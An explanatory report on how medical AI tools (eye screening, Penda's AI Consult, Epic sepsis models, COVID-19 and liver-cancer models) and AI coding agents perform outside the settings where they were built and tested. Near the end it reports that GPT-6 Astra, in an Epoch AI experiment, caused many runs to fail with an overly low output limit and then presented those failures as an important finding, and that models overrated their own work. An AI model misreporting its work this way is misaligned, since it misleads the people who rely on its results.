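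In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, the system has since screened more than 600,000 people. Brant and colleagues had American ophthalmologists grade 4,537 randomly chosen photographs taken at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. On gradable photographs, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for the two most severe stages. The few severe cases it graded too low still got a referral, because it had graded them as moderate disease.

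The system rejected 20.9% of these photographs, about the same share as in the Thai clinics, although some of its training images came from India. This supports the view that unfamiliarity with Thailand did not cause the rejections there. The ophthalmologists rejected only 13.1%, so they could grade at least 351 of the 947 images that the system had rejected. People over 60 were more than twice as likely as younger people to have an image rejected.

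The Indian sites had a better routine for bad photographs. Staff could take up to three of each eye, and if all of them failed, they used drops to widen the pupils and tried again. At some sites an ophthalmologist also reviewed cases remotely. These measures can save a patient a trip even if the filter doesn't improve. Google could also loosen the filter, but the system would then grade worse pictures and might miss more disease.

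### A tool that Penda built for its own clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, designed AI Consult around its clinics' workflow. The tool is a language-model assistant that checks clinicians' decisions. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and treat everything from coughs to chest pain. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested the tool in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The team came from Penda, Nairobi County and OpenAI, and OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

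An earlier version of Penda's tool, released in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button to ask for it. Penda's reviewers checked 100 cases and rated the advice good or outstanding in 85 and harmful in none. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice, a problem that an accuracy test would also have missed.

The 2025 version runs in the background. When a clinician finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, along with a prompt containing Kenyan clinical guidelines and details of Penda's practice. The reply appears as a green tick if there is no concern, a yellow bell for advice the clinician may want to read, or a red pop-up for a serious concern. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before they continue, but they can reject the advice.

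Much of the design work concerned timing and thresholds. Penda first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had usually explained the plan to the patient and were reluctant to change it. Early versions also gave too many red alerts for gaps in a patient's medical history. The alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinics' routine too much, so Penda set a more lenient threshold. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, still triggered a red alert.

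Google faced a similar choice with its quality filter, because a strict standard is safer in each case but makes more work for a busy clinic. Penda ran both the clinics and the tool, so it could see the added safety and the extra work.

### What changed after the first month

The study ran from January 30 to April 18, 2025, in 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult. For the others, the tool ran silently so that Penda could see which alerts they would have received. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, though their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

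In the first month, clinicians with the tool left nearly as many red alerts unresolved as their colleagues without it would have. Researchers who watched them work found that the advice often came too late. The software had slowed down as more clinicians used it at once, a problem that testing before release had not revealed. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also changed the prompts so that the tool stopped suggesting tests its clinics didn't have.

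Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so even a fast alert came too late. Penda coached them to write during the visit. Colleagues at each clinic promoted the tool, and managers showed clinicians how their share of visits with unresolved red alerts compared with other people's. That share fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed near 40% in the comparison group.

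The table shows how many fewer errors clinicians with AI Consult made than those without it.

| Type of error | First month | March 1 to April 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The first-month reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors could have been due to chance, but the later ones were statistically significant. According to the study's figures, clinicians avoided a diagnostic error in one visit in 18 and a treatment error in one in 14. This implies treatment errors still occurred in about 49% of visits, down from 57%.

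Raters saw only the written record, which is a serious limitation. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write longer notes, and a doctor reading a fuller note may judge the same care more favourably. The better scores probably reflect both better care and better notes. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly, after allowing for chance, on whether it contained an error. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

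Correct advice could still fail to help. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult produced several red alerts, including one to give oxygen. Red alerts didn't reliably appear on the screen at that stage, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The team found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

### Whether patients recovered sooner

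Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

A later randomised trial measured patients' outcomes more directly. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics, according to the medical news service epocrates, and randomised 103 clinical officers, according to ReachMD. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of other patients, which was again not a significant difference. Hospital admissions and deaths were also similar. But the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that clinicians with the tool made better decisions.

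The trial makes a large short-term benefit unlikely, but it was too small to rule out a modest one. If we assume the two groups were about the same size and ignore that each clinician treated many patients, the true effect could be anywhere from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 points more. A 13% reduction in failures, matching the earlier fall in treatment errors, would be less than 0.3 points. Most people at a primary care clinic get better within two weeks anyway, which leaves little room for improvement.

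A 14-day measure also misses some benefits. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy whom clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a murmur she says she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, his cold might well have cleared up within 14 days, and the visit would have looked like a success.

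### How much the local work explains

The best evidence that Penda's local work helped is that the tool did little for diagnosis and treatment in its first month and more afterwards, in the same clinics and with largely the same design. But Penda sped up the software, revised the prompts and coached staff over the same few weeks, while clinicians were also gaining practice, so the study can't show which of these mattered. The margins of error for the two periods also overlap, and the tool's effect on ordering tests got slightly smaller.

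It is even harder to say how much the Kenyan content of the prompt helped, because nobody tested a version without it. Some clinicians thought it wasn't enough and asked for closer alignment with Kenyan guidelines and for treatments that use locally available drugs.

Comparing AI Consult with the Thai system can't show the value of local design either. Google's team also worked with local staff and changed its procedures after watching them work. The two tools also do different jobs. If AI Consult gives no answer, the clinician can carry on as before, but when the Thai system gave no answer, the patient originally had to see a specialist. AI Consult might therefore have caused less disruption even if Google had designed it in California. To measure the value of local design, researchers could give some clinics a standard version of a tool and others a version that their own staff had adapted,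 with the same training for both.

Penda's good results with AI Consult also come from a home setting. Penda had used electronic records since 2017, and earlier automated reminders and other improvements had raised its clinicians' adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. A Nairobi clinic that keeps paper records would be outside that home setting.

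## Sepsis alerts and other clinical predictions at new hospitals

Penda adapted AI Consult to clinics that it ran. Hundreds of American hospitals have instead used a ready-made model to warn them when a patient may be developing sepsis. The model comes from Epic Systems, which also supplies their electronic patient records. Epic based the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation, and released it in 2018.

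Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but in the first hours doctors often can't tell whether a patient has sepsis or something else. The model rescores each patient every 15 to 20 minutes, on a scale from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the score that sets off an alert.

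### The test at Michigan

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital had no part in building the model, measured an AUC of 0.63.

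The study covered 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which (7%) involved sepsis. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Of those, 843 involved sepsis, so about 12% of the flags were correct and the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the 843, so the model flagged 38 stays for every sepsis case it caught that hadn't received timely antibiotics.

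Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

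The complaint about the threshold can't explain the low AUC, because AUC is calculated across all possible thresholds. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The complaint about tuning is stronger, and Epic later built local tuning into the model.

### Three changes at once

Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition he considers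 imprecise. The fall to 0.63 therefore reflects the combined effect of new patients, a new definition of sepsis and a new rule about which predictions count, which later studies help to separate.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, isolated the effect of the definition, though for the model's second version. They ran it silently on 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts and scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (the usual research definition) and 0.85 under the CDC's. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. A buyer who compares two vendors' AUCs without checking their definitions could easily conclude from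 a gap of this size that one model is better when only the definitions differ.

Timing had a larger effect. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the first version on 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and changed only which predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were correct |
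|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the bottom row, the flags were correct about as often as random picks would have been. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already started treatment. In 85% of the sepsis cases, signs of treatment appeared before the patient met the formal criteria.

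The top and middle rows probably exaggerate the change somewhat. Kamran and colleagues gave each stay its highest score over the period counted, so a longer period offers more chances of a high score. Patients with sepsis stayed in hospital for a median of 268 hours and other patients for 86, which makes the model look better in the top row. In the middle row, sepsis patients had fewer chances of a high score than other patients, because half of them met the criteria within about five hours. The bottom row is also a strict test, because it treats an order for a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis) as a sign of treatment. When the researchers counted every prediction up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUC was 0.55, which is still close to guessing.

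The model's performance also varies with patient mix. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. In very sick patients, sepsis may be hard to distinguish from their other illnesses. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's AUC in this study was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of encounters involved sepsis, and 0.72 at the two with rates below 5%.

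Even 0.72 is below the bottom of Epic's range. Patient mix can explain why the model did worse at some of the nine hospitals than at others, but not why it scored below Epic's figures at all nine, unless sepsis was unusually easy to predict in patients at Epic's three health systems, which Epic has not named.

The main cause of the gap is therefore most likely the way Epic measured success. If so, the model was also weak at the original three health systems, and stricter timing rules would have shown this without testing it elsewhere. Familiarity may still have contributed, because Epic defined onset by what clinicians in its data did. Rescoring the original data by Michigan's rules would show how much of the gap remains when both results are measured the same way.

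### A second version, trained on local patients

Epic's second version, released in 2022, replaced the regression formula with decision trees and the billing codes with the Sepsis-3 definition. Hospitals can also train this version further on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems. For the last two columns, they set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

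| Health system | Sepsis rate | Median stay | AUC | Threshold | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.9 days | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 1.25 days | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.7% | 0.2 days | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 2.2% | 0.2 days | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The AUCs match or exceed the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, except at Michigan, which was just below. On the same visits, the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84, so the new version is better, but by less than a comparison with the 0.63 from 2021 suggests. The 2021 study covered only people admitted to hospital, whereas Wong and colleagues also counted people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom are easy to distinguish from sepsis patients. In the Massachusetts study, the AUC under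 Sepsis-3 was 0.89 over all visits and 0.75 among people admitted from the emergency department.

The model did best at MetroHealth, a hospital that mainly serves patients with little money or insurance, and worst at a leading university hospital. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI worked only at prestigious centres.

The thresholds also show why a hospital shouldn't copy another's settings. At Michigan, Emory's threshold of 37 would catch well under 60% of sepsis cases. Similarly, a single face recognition threshold gives different error rates for different groups.

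The table leaves out some failures. The new version can't reliably score patients in their first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded those who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no count. They made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting them as missed lowers the share of Michigan's cases that the model caught from 60% to 42%. An alert might have added little for people who were so ill on arrival, but excluding them is similar to excluding unreadable photographs when testing an eye-screening system.

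The new version seems to depend less on what clinicians have already done. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate, the AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Dutta and colleagues found a larger fall, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they used only scores from before the first lactate order.

A warning can come before a patient meets the formal definition of sepsis and still come after clinicians would have started treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Emory's median warning came 1.9 hours before that point. Reading a summary is easier than treating patients during a shift,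 so the clinicians might have acted later in practice, but the survey suggests that many models are trained to predict a point later than when treatment should start.

All four health systems, and Mass General Brigham, trained the second version on their own records before using it. The results show that a hospital can train Epic's model to predict sepsis in its own patients, but not how well a copy trained elsewhere would work at a new hospital. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to check the model locally. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version and that more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

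### Why the share of correct alerts depends on the disease rate

The share of alerts that are correct can change from one hospital to the next even if the model is equally good at both. It depends on how common the disease is:

share correct = (sensitivity × disease rate) / [sensitivity × disease rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − disease rate)]

A hypothetical model flags 60% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity), clears 96% of those without it (its specificity), and is run on 10,000 patients at each of two hospitals.

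| | Hospital with 2% sepsis | Hospital with 6% sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 600 |
| Correct alerts | 120 | 360 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,800 | 9,400 |
| False alarms | 392 | 376 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 23% | 49% |

Three out of four alerts would be wrong at the first hospital, compared with about half at the second, so nurses at the first might start to ignore them.

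This example uses MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity, and its two sepsis rates are close to those of MetroHealth and Oregon. In reality, only 26% of Oregon's alerts were correct, because the model's specificity there was 88%. The model was much worse at recognising patients without sepsis in Oregon than at MetroHealth, but Oregon's higher sepsis rate hid most of the difference. Someone comparing 20% with 26% would conclude that the model worked a little better in Oregon.

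*AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a review of 34 studies, found sepsis rates from 0.15% to 50%. The model in the example would be right in about 2% of its alerts at the lowest rate and 94% at the highest.

### A COVID-19 model from Oxford in Vietnam

Transfers between countries combine all of these problems. In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to spot COVID-19 in patients arriving at hospital, using their vital signs and blood tests. The training data came from Oxford and included 701 confirmed cases and 114,957 visits from before the pandemic. They then tested the network on later patients in Oxford, at three other British hospital groups and at two hospitals in Vietnam. To make the comparison fair, they used only measurements that the Vietnamese hospitals also recorded.

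At the British sites, the AUC was between about 0.76 and 0.82. The table shows the results in Vietnam.

| Model | Ho Chi Minh City | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| British model as built | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Model trained from scratch at the same hospital | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| British model with further training in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The middle row helps show whether the Vietnamese patients were harder for any model to classify. Models trained only on local patients still fell far short of the British results, so unfamiliarity probably caused less than half of the original drop in Ho Chi Minh City and perhaps a little over half in Hanoi. However, the local models were trained on few patients and might have closed more of the gap with more data.

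The task was probably harder in Vietnam, because both hospitals there specialise in infectious diseases and were taking the most severe COVID-19 cases. The British hospitals' data covered everyone who came in, and COVID-19 is easier to tell from a broken leg than from bacterial pneumonia. This difference between general and specialist hospitals would have caused trouble within Britain too.

Data-entry errors may explain some of the drop in performance. One patient in the Vietnamese data had a haemoglobin level of 11 grams per litre, which is barely compatible with life. Yang and colleagues suspect that someone entered a value in grams per decilitre, a unit ten times as large. They left such values in because a model in use would receive them too. Part of a large drop in performance can come from a mistake that is simple to correct, as with the German detector that drew boxes of the wrong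 size around American cars.

The British threshold was almost useless in Ho Chi Minh City. The model flagged 91% of patients with COVID-19 and 86% of patients without it. About 76% of its flags were still correct, because 75% of the patients there had COVID-19. A hospital that looked only at that 76% would have thought the model was doing well, although flagging every patient would have been correct 75% of the time.

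### Liver cancer abroad

A liver-cancer model gives a cleaner example of the effect of an unfamiliar setting. Researchers from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, MIT and TriNetX, a company that runs a network of hospital records, built it to find people at high risk of the most common liver cancer 6 to 36 months before diagnosis. They published the study in *JHEP Reports*, and TriNetX's *Your Clinical AI Works in the U.S.* summarises the results.

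The model was trained on records from 46,679 people with the cancer and 1.1 million without it, at 64 American healthcare organisations. Its AUC was 0.93 in the United States but fell to 0.84 on records from 29 organisations in Brazil, Colombia, Georgia, India and Taiwan, which included 5,992 people with the cancer. Retraining the model on records from those countries raised its AUC to 0.92, and models trained only on the foreign records reached 0.94.

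That last result matters most for identifying the cause. Local training brought the models up to the American standard here, whereas in Vietnam it left them well below the British one. The foreign patients were evidently no harder to rank for a model trained on similar patients, so the drop to 0.84 came from what the American model had or hadn't learned. TriNetX mentions differences in the causes of liver disease, risk factors, how doctors document them and who gets screened, but the summary doesn't include how much each contributed. The company sells access to the kind of data that retraining needs, so it benefits from this conclusion, though the numbers support it.

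A model with a high AUC can also be wrong in most of its warnings. At the threshold the researchers chose for the United States, the model had a specificity of 96.8%, but only about 1.4% of the people it flagged would get the cancer within three years, because the disease is rare. Doctors might still accept that rate if the next step is an inexpensive scan. In a country with half the cancer rate, only about 0.7% of flagged people would get the cancer in that time, even if the model worked just as well.

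The 0.84 figure combines results from five countries, so the model could have worked nearly as well in Taiwan as in Boston but much worse in Brazil. The MIT study of chest X-rays showed that a model with a good average at a new hospital can still fail many patients there. Jarvis adds that models with better overall results did worse on patients with an enlarged mediastinum, the central part of the chest, or with diseases of the lining around the lungs. A model might, for instance, rely on a marking that one hospital puts on its X-rays, just as other models rely on chest tubes. Retraining can raise the average without removing such a shortcut, so the retrained liver model also needs separate results for each country.

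### Whose patients are in the studies

Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, reviewed studies of medical AI that had regulatory approval or was already in clinical use. They screened 296,499 articles published up to January 2024 and included 171 studies, with 209,772 patients in total. Of the 164 studies with a known patient location, 28.7% were from China, 18.9% from the United States, 6.7% from the United Kingdom and 6.1% from South Korea. Only 4.9%, or about eight studies, were from lower-middle-income countries, and none were from low-income countries. Within China and the United States, most samples came from wealthy regions or cities.

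Medical AI therefore has at least two large home settings, including the United States and China, so "Western" is an inaccurate label for them. A hospital in rural Sichuan may differ as much from the hospitals in the Chinese test data as a hospital in Lagos does from those in the American data.

The review also compares AI with clinicians on the same cases. When patients came from the city or country where developers had built the model, AI was right 82.9% of the time and clinicians 77.3%. In other places, AI was right 74.1% of the time and clinicians 76.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI's accuracy was almost nine percentage points lower in these other places, while clinicians' was only one point lower. If the cases there had been harder, clinicians should have done much worse on them too.

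This is some of the broadest evidence for home-turf bias in medicine, but it compares different studies of different diseases rather than the same models at home and away. Much of the gap could come from a few models in the second group that deal with difficult diseases, particularly if those diseases are difficult mainly for software. Chen and colleagues also had to exclude 339 of 510 eligible studies because they lacked data on patients or performance. In lower-middle-income countries, AI scored 76.7% and clinicians 82.2%. Chen and colleagues treat this as rough parity because the difference wasn't significant, but about eight studies are too few to establish parity.

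Reviews of narrower fields found similar gaps. *Discriminative performance of externally validated dementia risk prediction models* covers 36 studies, 87% of them in high-income countries and none in low- or lower-middle-income ones. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection* found that most of the 37 studies of sepsis models for intensive care came from China and the United States.

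Many studies test a model only at their own site. *Studies of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that 47 of 3,106 registered studies (1.5%) mentioned external validation. Nine of those 47 were outside high-income countries, including six in China. Researchers may externally validate a model without mentioning it in the registry, so the true share is probably higher.

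### Models that kept their accuracy

Some of the prediction models Epic sells lost far less accuracy than the first sepsis model did. Patel and colleagues compared the company's figures with pooled results from independent studies.

| Epic model | What it predicts | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in independent studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | Unplanned transfer to intensive care, or death | 0.80 | 0.79 |
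| Unplanned Readmission | Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis Model, first version | Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | Death | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Risk of Patient No-Show | A missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The Deterioration Index held up over 542,983 encounters in seven studies, although its AUC ranged from 0.63 in a group of 500 COVID-19 patients to 0.85 in a hospital in Connecticut. The readmission model even survived a move to Switzerland, where its AUC was 0.69 at a hospital in Lucerne, compared with between 0.71 and 0.76 for general inpatients in American hospitals. (Patel and colleagues rated the Swiss study as at high risk of bias because its patients differ from Americans, which makes sense for a review meant for American hospitals.)

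The British COVID-19 model also transferred well within Britain, performing slightly better in Portsmouth than in Oxford, where it was trained. Google's eye-screening system kept its accuracy on the Thai and Indian photographs it graded, but it rejected some.

In most of these successes, people at the old and new sites would agree on whether the predicted event had happened, such as a transfer to intensive care or, at the British hospitals, a case of COVID-19 confirmed by a laboratory test. With sepsis, by contrast, changing the definition more than doubled the number of cases in the same Massachusetts hospitals. The successful models were also mostly tested on patients similar to those in their training data, such as everyone arriving at a British emergency department.

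Even when the outcome is as clear as death, a model can perform worse at new hospitals. The End-of-Life Care Index's AUC fell by 0.13 in independent studies. Two of the three studies covered only cancer patients, and it is harder to rank patients by risk when all of them are seriously ill. In the third, which covered adults aged 65 and over, the AUC was 0.82, still below Epic's figure. Missed appointments are as easy to record as deaths, but the no-show model also did badly. Low blood pressure is dangerous in any city, whereas whether someone turns up for an appointment may depend on the local buses, their employer and whether the clinic phones to remind them. This would explain why the Deterioration Index's performance dropped less at new hospitals than the no-show model's, but five models from one company are too few to test the idea.

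## AI agents tested on software engineers' work

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Many of the main tests of agents consist of programming tasks, which the people who build agents know very well because they write software for a living. A good score may therefore be weak evidence of how well an agent would do a lawyer's job, or even a programmer's job at another company.

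### What the tests contain

The best-known coding test is SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, describe it as 500 Python problems that focus on simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects. The problems come from just 12 projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Each problem starts with a bug report or request that someone posted on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The agent gets this post and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a change (a "patch"). It succeeds if the patched program passes tests that the agent hasn't seen.

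"Verified" refers to the quality of the problems. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that some tests in the original SWE-bench rejected correct fixes and that many problem descriptions were too vague. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 problems and remove the bad ones. This made the scores more trustworthy for Python bug fixes, but the benchmark still didn't cover other kinds of software, such as Java projects or a company's payroll system.

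*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks with the jobs people hold in the United States. The researchers had a language model label the benchmark tasks by occupation and skill. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which by their count accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Very few tasks came from other fields that also do most of their work on computers.

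| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

The labels are somewhat uncertain. People who checked a sample of them agreed with the language model about 90% of the time, but one task can count towards several fields. Only eight of the 43 benchmarks are in the study's software engineering category, so some of the concentration probably comes from web, office and science tasks that the model also labelled as computing.

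Employment is also an imperfect yardstick. Programmers use agents far more than most managers do, so a test suite full of programming may match real use better than it matches the labour market. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, defend a similar approach. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in eleven fields where they expect the best models to matter most, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. The eleven include chip design, AI alignment and self-improving AI, so choosing fields this way can lead back to the AI industry. *JobBench* (2026) starts instead from the tasks workers want to delegate.

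These counts describe only what the tests cover, so they show that a performance gap in management could easily stay hidden, but not that there is one.

### Another language or operating system

Models have more text to learn from in some programming languages than in others. An agent could make twice as many mistakes in Java or Rust as in Python, and a test in Python alone wouldn't show it. Comparing scores from separate Python and Java tests can't isolate the effect of the language, because the Java projects might have harder bugs. A clean comparison needs the same program, with the same bug, written in both languages.

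Some evidence of a language gap comes from the shell, the program an agent uses to run commands. Agents use PowerShell by default on Windows and usually bash or zsh on Linux and macOS. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) reports that models train on far more bash than PowerShell, write bash more fluently and recover from bash errors more reliably. It doesn't give success rates, so the size of the gap is unknown.

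The operating system can also affect which tools an agent chooses. Microsoft gave four models the same prompts on Windows and Linux. Several chose .NET, Microsoft's own programming platform, on Windows, and Python or Node.js on Linux. One switched completely, from Python on Linux to .NET on Windows. The switch may suit Windows users well, but a developer who tests only on Linux would be grading Python programs while Windows users received .NET ones. The effect is largest when the prompt leaves the choice open, as in "build a REST API", and naming the language in the prompt can override it.

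Microsoft's testers also found that their own setup may have influenced a test of whether agents would choose Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, when the prompt didn't name a provider. The agent chose Azure, but the test ran under the user name "azureuser", which appeared in every file path, so the testers couldn't tell whether the agent preferred Azure or was responding to the user name. In other tests, folder names such as "demo" and "poc" (proof of concept) seemed to encourage agents to skip security features, as if the program were disposable.

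A lower score on Windows wouldn't prove that an agent works less well there, because the tests themselves may be better suited to Linux. OpenAI found that some of the original SWE-bench tests could fail for no good reason depending on the operating system or the version of Python.

### Private code

Most professional programmers work on code that outsiders can't see. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) lists what public coding tests leave out, including a company's own software libraries, its team's conventions and the instruction files that steer its agents. Models also train on public code. According to Brand and Denain, there is a high risk that models have already seen SWE-bench Verified's problems during training.

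Microsoft argues that benchmark scores are rising faster than real-world results, but its article illustrates this with a sketch rather than data. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) provides some data. The company licensed private code from working businesses and tested eight combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. In one task, the agent had to fix a billing service that had stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some needed a rate from an outside tax service, and some charged no tax. Some customers were exempt everywhere.

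Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did best, completing 38.8% of attempts, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored lowest, at 16.2%. Each combination made eight attempts at each of ten tasks, so the top two had 31 and 27 successes. Repeated attempts show how consistent an agent is on those ten tasks, but they can't make up for having so few tasks, because a single task that an agent always solves adds ten percentage points to its score.

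These results show that agents often fail at this kind of work, but not that private code is the reason. The tasks also involve several connected services, leave many details for the agent to discover, and include languages other than Python. By comparison, in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the official fixes in a sample from SWE-bench Verified changed only about 17 lines on average. To isolate the effect of private code, Specific Labs could match each task with one of similar size in a public project that uses the same language. It could also have good engineers who have never seen the company's code try the tasks, since unfamiliar code is hard for people too.

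### A test at Epoch AI

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models as agents on 11 tasks from its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, group the tasks into graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. It attempted each task once, without human help.

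Epoch's researchers scored the results against the standards they apply to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. They warn that this doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the work, because the criteria it met may have been the easier ones and somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models.

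A second round in November covered newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie, however, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, so Epoch couldn't simply have used them as graders.

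The index alone gave no reason to expect a 17-point difference between the two leading models, whose predecessors had tied a month earlier. But the small number of tasks makes the difference less certain. If the November round had 11 tasks like the October one, failing a single task completely would lower a model's score by about nine points.

Epoch's choice of tasks also helps explain why no model passed any of them. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps a test useful for tracking progress, but the test then can't show what share of Epoch's work agents can do.

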